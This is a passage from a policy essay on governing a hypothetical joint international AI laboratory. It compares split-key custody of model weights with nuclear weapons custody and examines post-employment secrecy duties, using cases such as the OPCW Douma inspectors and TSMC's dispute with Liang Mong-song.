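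### American nuclear weapons in allied countries

Since the 1950s the United States has stationed nuclear weapons in Europe that allied forces could use in a war only after the American president released them. Until then the weapons stay in American custody.

At first this control was weak. Members of a congressional committee who toured European bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, the permissive action links mentioned earlier, for nuclear weapons in Europe. With these locks in place, an ally that overpowered the guards could not readily have used the weapons.

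France's experience with American nuclear weapons shows both how well custody can work and why some states reject it. President Charles de Gaulle refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons on French soil without French control, so in 1959 the Americans moved about 200 aircraft to other countries. French units in West Germany still had access to American warheads, which stayed in American custody. Because of that custody, the United States could withdraw the warheads when France left NATO's military command in 1966. By then, however, France had nuclear weapons of its own.

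Ukraine is closer to the case of a state that leaves with a locked copy. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Many analysts thought Ukraine could eventually have bypassed the locks, but the locks gave the other governments time to negotiate. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for security assurances, reactor fuel and financial help, and the last ones left in 1996.

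In most of these cases one country owned the weapons and held the codes, so they are better precedents for control by a single supplier than for joint custody. The Thor missile, which Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963, was an exception. A British and an American officer each held a key, and a launch required both keys.

AI weights are also harder to guard than nuclear weapons, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, with nothing missing for a guard to notice. And a model is useful only while it is running, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay locked up for its whole life. The reserve model is the closest parallel to a stored weapon, since members would hope never to unlock it.

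### Delay, deadlock and theft

Needing other members' permission would slow research down. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. In the table, each of nine members is assumed to have a 90 per cent chance of approving a routine request within a day, independently of the others.

| Shares needed | Members that can block | Chance of approval within a day | Other old shares a leaver would need |
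|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 99% | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 77% | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 39% | 8 |

Six looks like a sensible choice. If members decided independently, the chance of getting six approvals from the remaining eight after one member left would still be 96 per cent. In a real dispute, members would not decide independently, and three allies of the departing state could block approval by refusing together.

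Waiting even a day before each experiment would be too slow, because researchers change the weights each time they train a model further. The founders could approve a month's work at once, but the weights would then be readable on the laboratory's machines for that month. Sealed hardware could also hinder safety researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings, unless the approved software allowed it.

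Under joint custody, a thief could read the model by stealing six shares and the encrypted file, so its safety would depend partly on the six founders with the weakest security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that developers may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. The founders could provide that help, but they would also have to defend nine key stores instead of one. An attacker who only wanted to do damage could destroy four shares, which would leave the founders permanently unable to open the file unless they had backups. Stealing the keys used to sign chip licences could be worse, because an attacker might be able to disable chips in every member state at once.

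### Whether the United States would accept it

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The United States could build frontier models alone, so the other members would have to offer it something in return for sharing control of them, such as money, researchers or a secure supply of chipmaking equipment.

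MacAskill's proposal gives other countries real influence over only a few major decisions, partly to make it acceptable to the United States. Even so, Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" shared shut-off switches. The suggested alternative is for each founding country to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If each country's share of the chips matched its share of the investment, the other eight founders could together destroy 22 per cent of them, and the United States would still have the rest if it seized the project.

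Smaller states have reasons to object too. Ansari expects many governments to reject chips that others can disable remotely, and the suspension of June 2026 will have strengthened their reluctance. It would help if several governments shared the power to disable the chips, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Aarne and Petrie argue that states falling behind in AI may prefer to press for guarantees early, while they still have military and economic leverage. The leading state would rather promise not to threaten the others than give them a veto over its work. A jointly held reserve would be an easier first request than a veto because it needs no new chips while locked and would leave the United States free to run its own copy of the model.

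## Secrecy duties that outlast employment

Split keys and sealed hardware can stop a departing state from opening a file, but its researchers will still remember how the laboratory built the model. The laboratory could make them promise secrecy before they start work and keep the promise after they leave, an obligation known as a post-service duty. International organisations have imposed such duties for decades.

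### What the existing rules require

Regulation 1.2 of the UN Staff Regulations forbids staff to share information from their work with any government or person if they know, or ought to know, that it is not public. They may share it only if their duties require it or the Secretary-General agrees. The obligation continues after they leave, with no time limit.

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their official duties. The article does not mention former staff, but the agency's staff regulations extend the duty to them with a rule much like the UN's. A letter from Iran quotes both texts in complaining that confidential details of its nuclear programme had been leaking for two decades (IAEA, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission*, 2021). Member states also promise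 in Article VII.F not to influence staff in their work, but that promise does not cover former staff.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has stronger rules. Article 194 of its treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) requires anyone who learns protected information through dealings with Euratom, including contractors, to keep it secret even after those dealings end. Each member state must treat a breach as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute offenders within its jurisdiction if another member or the European Commission asks.

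The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the treaty banning chemical weapons, so its inspectors see inside military sites and private factories. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids OPCW staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions". Staff also sign personal secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

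| Organisation | Who has the duty | How long it lasts after they leave | What member states must do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Staff | No limit | Nothing in the clause itself |
| IAEA | Staff, including the head | No limit | Nothing in the clause itself |
| Euratom | Staff and anyone else with access | No limit | Prosecute on request |
| OPCW | Staff, including the head | No limit in the treaty; five years in the personal agreement | Help the investigation "to the extent possible" |

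### Punishing someone who has already left

Employers usually threaten dismissal, which cannot deter someone who has already left. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) lists three other penalties: a written censure, a ban on future jobs at the organisation, and the loss of money such as savings in its staff provident fund.

A joint laboratory could put more money at stake. Suppose it pays a researcher $300,000 a year and holds back a tenth of that until two years after they leave. After four years of work, the researcher would have $120,000 to lose. That might stop someone from selling a story to a newspaper, but a government that wanted a frontier training method could easily make up the researcher's loss.

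Financial penalties work better when a breach is easy to prove. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. The government only had to show that Snepp had published the book without the review he had agreed to, not that it contained secrets. A researcher who quietly briefed officials at home would leave no such public evidence.

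Serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution. Staff of international organisations normally have immunity from national courts for their official acts, but the OPCW's head can waive it if a serious breach has caused damage. A member state is then supposed to start proceedings. Governments never settled the details. While they were setting up the organisation, a working group of the OPCW's Preparatory Commission still listed prosecution and compensation as open questions and had received no further proposals on either.

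### The two Douma inspectors

The OPCW tried to enforce these duties after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed 43 people. Its fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May a website published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought people had more likely placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the attack.

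The OPCW opened an inquiry. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told member states that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A". It found that he had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and had given university professors a USB drive containing information classified at the highest level. It also found that he had shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

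"Inspector B" was Brendan Whelan, who drafted much of the mission's interim report and left in August 2018. The inquiry found that he had continued to discuss highly protected information with staff after leaving. It did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW judged the breaches deliberate and serious, and said both men had refused to cooperate. It also stressed that the mission had done most of its analysis after their involvement ended.

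According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), Henderson told a UN meeting that by the time of the interim report, the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He denied being a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the question.

Whelan (2026) describes his contacts with the OPCW as attempts to report misconduct. In March 2019 he wrote to the director-general that the final report had left out the opinion of German toxicologists who, he says, had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. He asked for a meeting but did not get one. In June the director-general reminded him by letter of his secrecy agreement, and later told staff not to engage with him. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article that takes Whelan's side, reports that one of the charges concerned his letters to the director-general, because they contained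 the toxicologists' classified findings.

Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) is highly critical of Whelan, pointing out that he had agreed to the interim report in writing and that the final report dealt with most of the material he accused the OPCW of suppressing. He had also presented internal evidence to an invited panel in Brussels, which is much harder to defend than writing to the head of the organisation.

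The evidence about the attack itself favours the OPCW. Independent experts read the leaked documents and concluded that these did not undermine the OPCW's report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. In 2023 a separate OPCW team found that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

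The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal set the penalties aside because the OPCW had not properly told him the charges, according to a summary by Almassian. It awarded him €20,000 in damages, less than the €350,000 he had first sought, and did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

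After about six years, the OPCW had no valid penalty against Whelan, whom it had publicly accused of a serious breach. A joint laboratory could avoid the OPCW's procedural mistakes. But even if the OPCW had won, a censure and a job ban would hardly have worried someone who had already moved on, and no government was employing him to tell it what he knew.

### When the home state wants the secret

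The remaining members cannot lawfully keep a departing state's researchers from going home just because of what they know. Once researchers are home, the police and courts with power over them are those of the state that wants the laboratory's methods. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

An organisation can do little when the person responsible for a breach is in a country outside its treaty. Under the OPCW's policy, the director-general may ask for permission to hold consultations "with the aim of encouraging that State" to act. This might work if a former employee had sold secrets for personal gain, but it would be pointless if the government had asked for them.

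A government might even compel disclosure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A researcher who went home to a country with such a law could be punished there for keeping the laboratory's secrets, or abroad for revealing them.

While a state is a member, Euratom's duty to prosecute has some force, because other members can demand a prosecution that the home state would rather avoid and can take a refusal to the European Court of Justice. But even then, the article may have a loophole. It forbids disclosure to an "unauthorised person", and another paragraph makes every member recognise the authorisations that the others grant. A government could clear its own officials and then argue that a researcher who briefed them had broken no rule.

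Once a state leaves the treaty, it no longer has to prosecute new breaches of secrecy. Members could argue that it must still act on breaches from before its exit, but they would have lost the usual means of enforcing that duty. The state can also change its criminal law. Section 11 of Britain's European Communities Act 1972 made it a crime to disclose classified Euratom information. Parliament repealed the Act, subject to transitional provisions, when Britain left Euratom and the European Union in 2020. The repeal probably did little harm, because Britain has other secrecy laws and stayed on good terms with Euratom. A hostile state could repeal its equivalent law in order to use the secrets.

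A joint laboratory's treaty could reduce the gap by requiring every member to make it a crime under its own law for laboratory staff of any nationality to disclose protected information anywhere. A researcher who broke the rule at home would then risk arrest when attending a conference or visiting a former colleague in a member state. This might deter people who value foreign travel, but it would be unfair to anyone whose government had forced them to talk, so the laws would need to allow a defence of coercion.

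The treaty could also bar the state itself, for some years after leaving, from ordering, asking or paying former staff to reveal protected information. The remaining members could enforce this without the state's courts, by keeping its deposit or refusing to readmit it. They would still have to prove that the state had broken the duty, perhaps with testimony from a researcher who had refused such a request.

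### Secrets and general skill

Even a willing court would protect only part of what a researcher knows. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), an English company sued a former sales manager who had set up a rival business. The courts distinguished trade secrets, which an employee must always keep secret, from confidential details that become part of the employee's own skill and experience. Employees must keep those details confidential while employed but may normally use them afterwards. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets similarly protects workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in their jobs.

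In a joint AI laboratory, the exact mixture of training data and the code for an unpublished method would be secrets. The ability to notice early that a training run is going wrong would be skill. Similarly, the French scientists who returned from the Montreal Laboratory brought home general ability in reactors and chemistry that no secrecy rule could have removed. Much knowledge falls between secrets and skill. For example, a researcher might remember that a certain approach failed and not try it again, without ever writing down or mentioning the failure.

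#### TSMC and Liang Mong-song

Some employers therefore restrict where former employees may work. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in February 2009 with a contract that barred him from joining a competitor for two years. He went to teach at a South Korean university with close ties to TSMC's rival Samsung. TSMC later said his students there were Samsung engineers. He joined Samsung itself in July 2011, a few months after the ban expired.

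TSMC sued Liang in Taiwan. In 2014 an appeal court forbade him to reveal TSMC's secrets or to work for Samsung until the end of 2015, well beyond the period in his contract. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the decision in August 2015, when the ban had only about four months left. By then Samsung was mass-producing a new generation of chips, having started before TSMC began making its equivalent. Liang later became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which went on to make chips of a similar generation.

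It is hard to say how much Liang contributed, since Samsung had thousands of other engineers and enormous budgets. The two-year ban did delay his formal move, which has some value in a fast-moving industry. But the final judgment came too late, even though TSMC had the advantage of suing a well-paid defendant from its own country in a home court. The remaining members of an AI agreement would be suing in the courts of the state that left.

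#### Limits on former intelligence staff

The United States has a similar ban for people who have held sensitive intelligence jobs. Since 2022 they have had to wait 30 months before working for a foreign government or a company it controls, and breaking the rule carries up to five years in prison. Congress later made the ban permanent for certain countries, including China and Russia. Taking the job is itself the offence, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the person revealed a secret.

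An earlier case helps explain why Congress wanted this. Three former American intelligence and military staff had worked for a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked into computers and phones for the Emirati government. In 2021 they agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under hacking and export laws. Unlike those laws, which applied to what they had done in the job, the new ban applies to taking the job at all.

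The ban suits a country that wants to keep its own experts from helping others. But a joint laboratory would ask each member to stop its citizens from helping their own country. A state might agree to this as a member, but it would have no reason to enforce it after leaving.

### Three researchers who go home

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each spent four years at the joint laboratory. Their state leaves the agreement, and all three go home.

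A ministry asks Ana for the laboratory's internal reports. Supplying them would clearly breach her duty of secrecy, whether she copied the files or writes down what she remembers of them. If she took files, the laboratory's access records may show what she opened and when. The duty gives her a good reason to refuse, and she may do so if she hopes to work abroad again. If she agrees, her own government will not prosecute her, but the remaining members could arrest her if she travelled.

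A university asks Ben to teach a course on training large models. He may teach from published papers and explain the general skills of the job, but not describe unpublished methods. His students will still ask which ideas are worth trying, and even a short answer could save them months of work. The remaining members would struggle to find out what he had said in class.

Britain had a comparable problem in 2022, when its defence ministry warned that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to train Chinese forces. Officials said at the time that the recruitment broke no British law. The pilots were selling skill and experience, and secrecy laws apply only if someone can show that they also revealed a secret.

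A company hires Carla to run its next training project. Nobody asks her for secrets and she reveals none, but she still chooses better settings because of what she learned, avoids experiments she knows will fail, and corrects her new colleagues' mistakes. A secrecy duty does not forbid any of this. A ban on working for competitors might, but her home state would have to enforce it against a project it wanted to succeed.

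Secrecy duties therefore work best against requests for documents and worst against ordinary employment, which is probably how the departing state would gain most. They still have some value even there, because Carla might accept the job but refuse to reproduce the laboratory's code, and the company would need time to write its own.

### The cost to staff and to safety

A long work ban would make it difficult to recruit good researchers, who usually have other offers. Employers can make the ban easier to accept by paying people to wait. Google DeepMind was reported in 2025 to be paying some British staff for up to a year not to join competitors. If 50 people left a joint laboratory each year and it paid each of them $300,000 to wait a year, it would spend $15 million annually, much less than the cost of a frontier model. But the researchers would fall behind in a fast-moving field, and the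 laboratory could not enforce their promise to wait in a state that had left the agreement.

Secrecy duties can also silence people who have noticed something wrong. OpenAI told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company, and dropped the practice after it became public in May 2024. A joint laboratory that held back pay to protect its methods could suppress complaints in the same way.

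International organisations have had similar disputes. According to a judgment by the United Nations Dispute Tribunal (2023), a senior official told a staff member that she would breach her duties if she raised suspected misconduct with anyone outside the UN. Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises the tribunal that ruled for Whelan for failing to protect a World Health Organization official in another case. The WHO's own appeal board had thought he probably qualified for protection. The network campaigns for whistleblowers, so its account is one-sided, but it suggests that staff cannot rely on these tribunals to protect them.

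Whatever the merits of Whelan's complaint, the Douma dispute suggests that staff would have more confidence in a channel that management did not control. Whelan says he could reach the director-general only through an official who had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over the attack. A joint laboratory could set up a small panel from several member states, cleared to read everything, and let current and former staff send it classified evidence of danger or misconduct without breaching their duty of secrecy. The panel should have to answer within a fixed time, because otherwise people with a serious warning would have a strong reason to go to the press or to their own government.

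Researchers also need to show their work to advance their careers. Someone who is not allowed to describe the last four years of work will find it hard to get a university post, and a vague secrecy duty will make careful people say less than they are allowed to. The laboratory could keep a list of what former staff must still protect and reply within, say, 30 days when someone asks to publish.

Secrecy duties for most items on that list could expire after about two years if methods keep going out of date as fast as they do now. Other secrets should be kept longer. A weakness in a widely used system should stay secret until people have fixed it, and what inspectors learned about another member's military sites might remain sensitive for decades.
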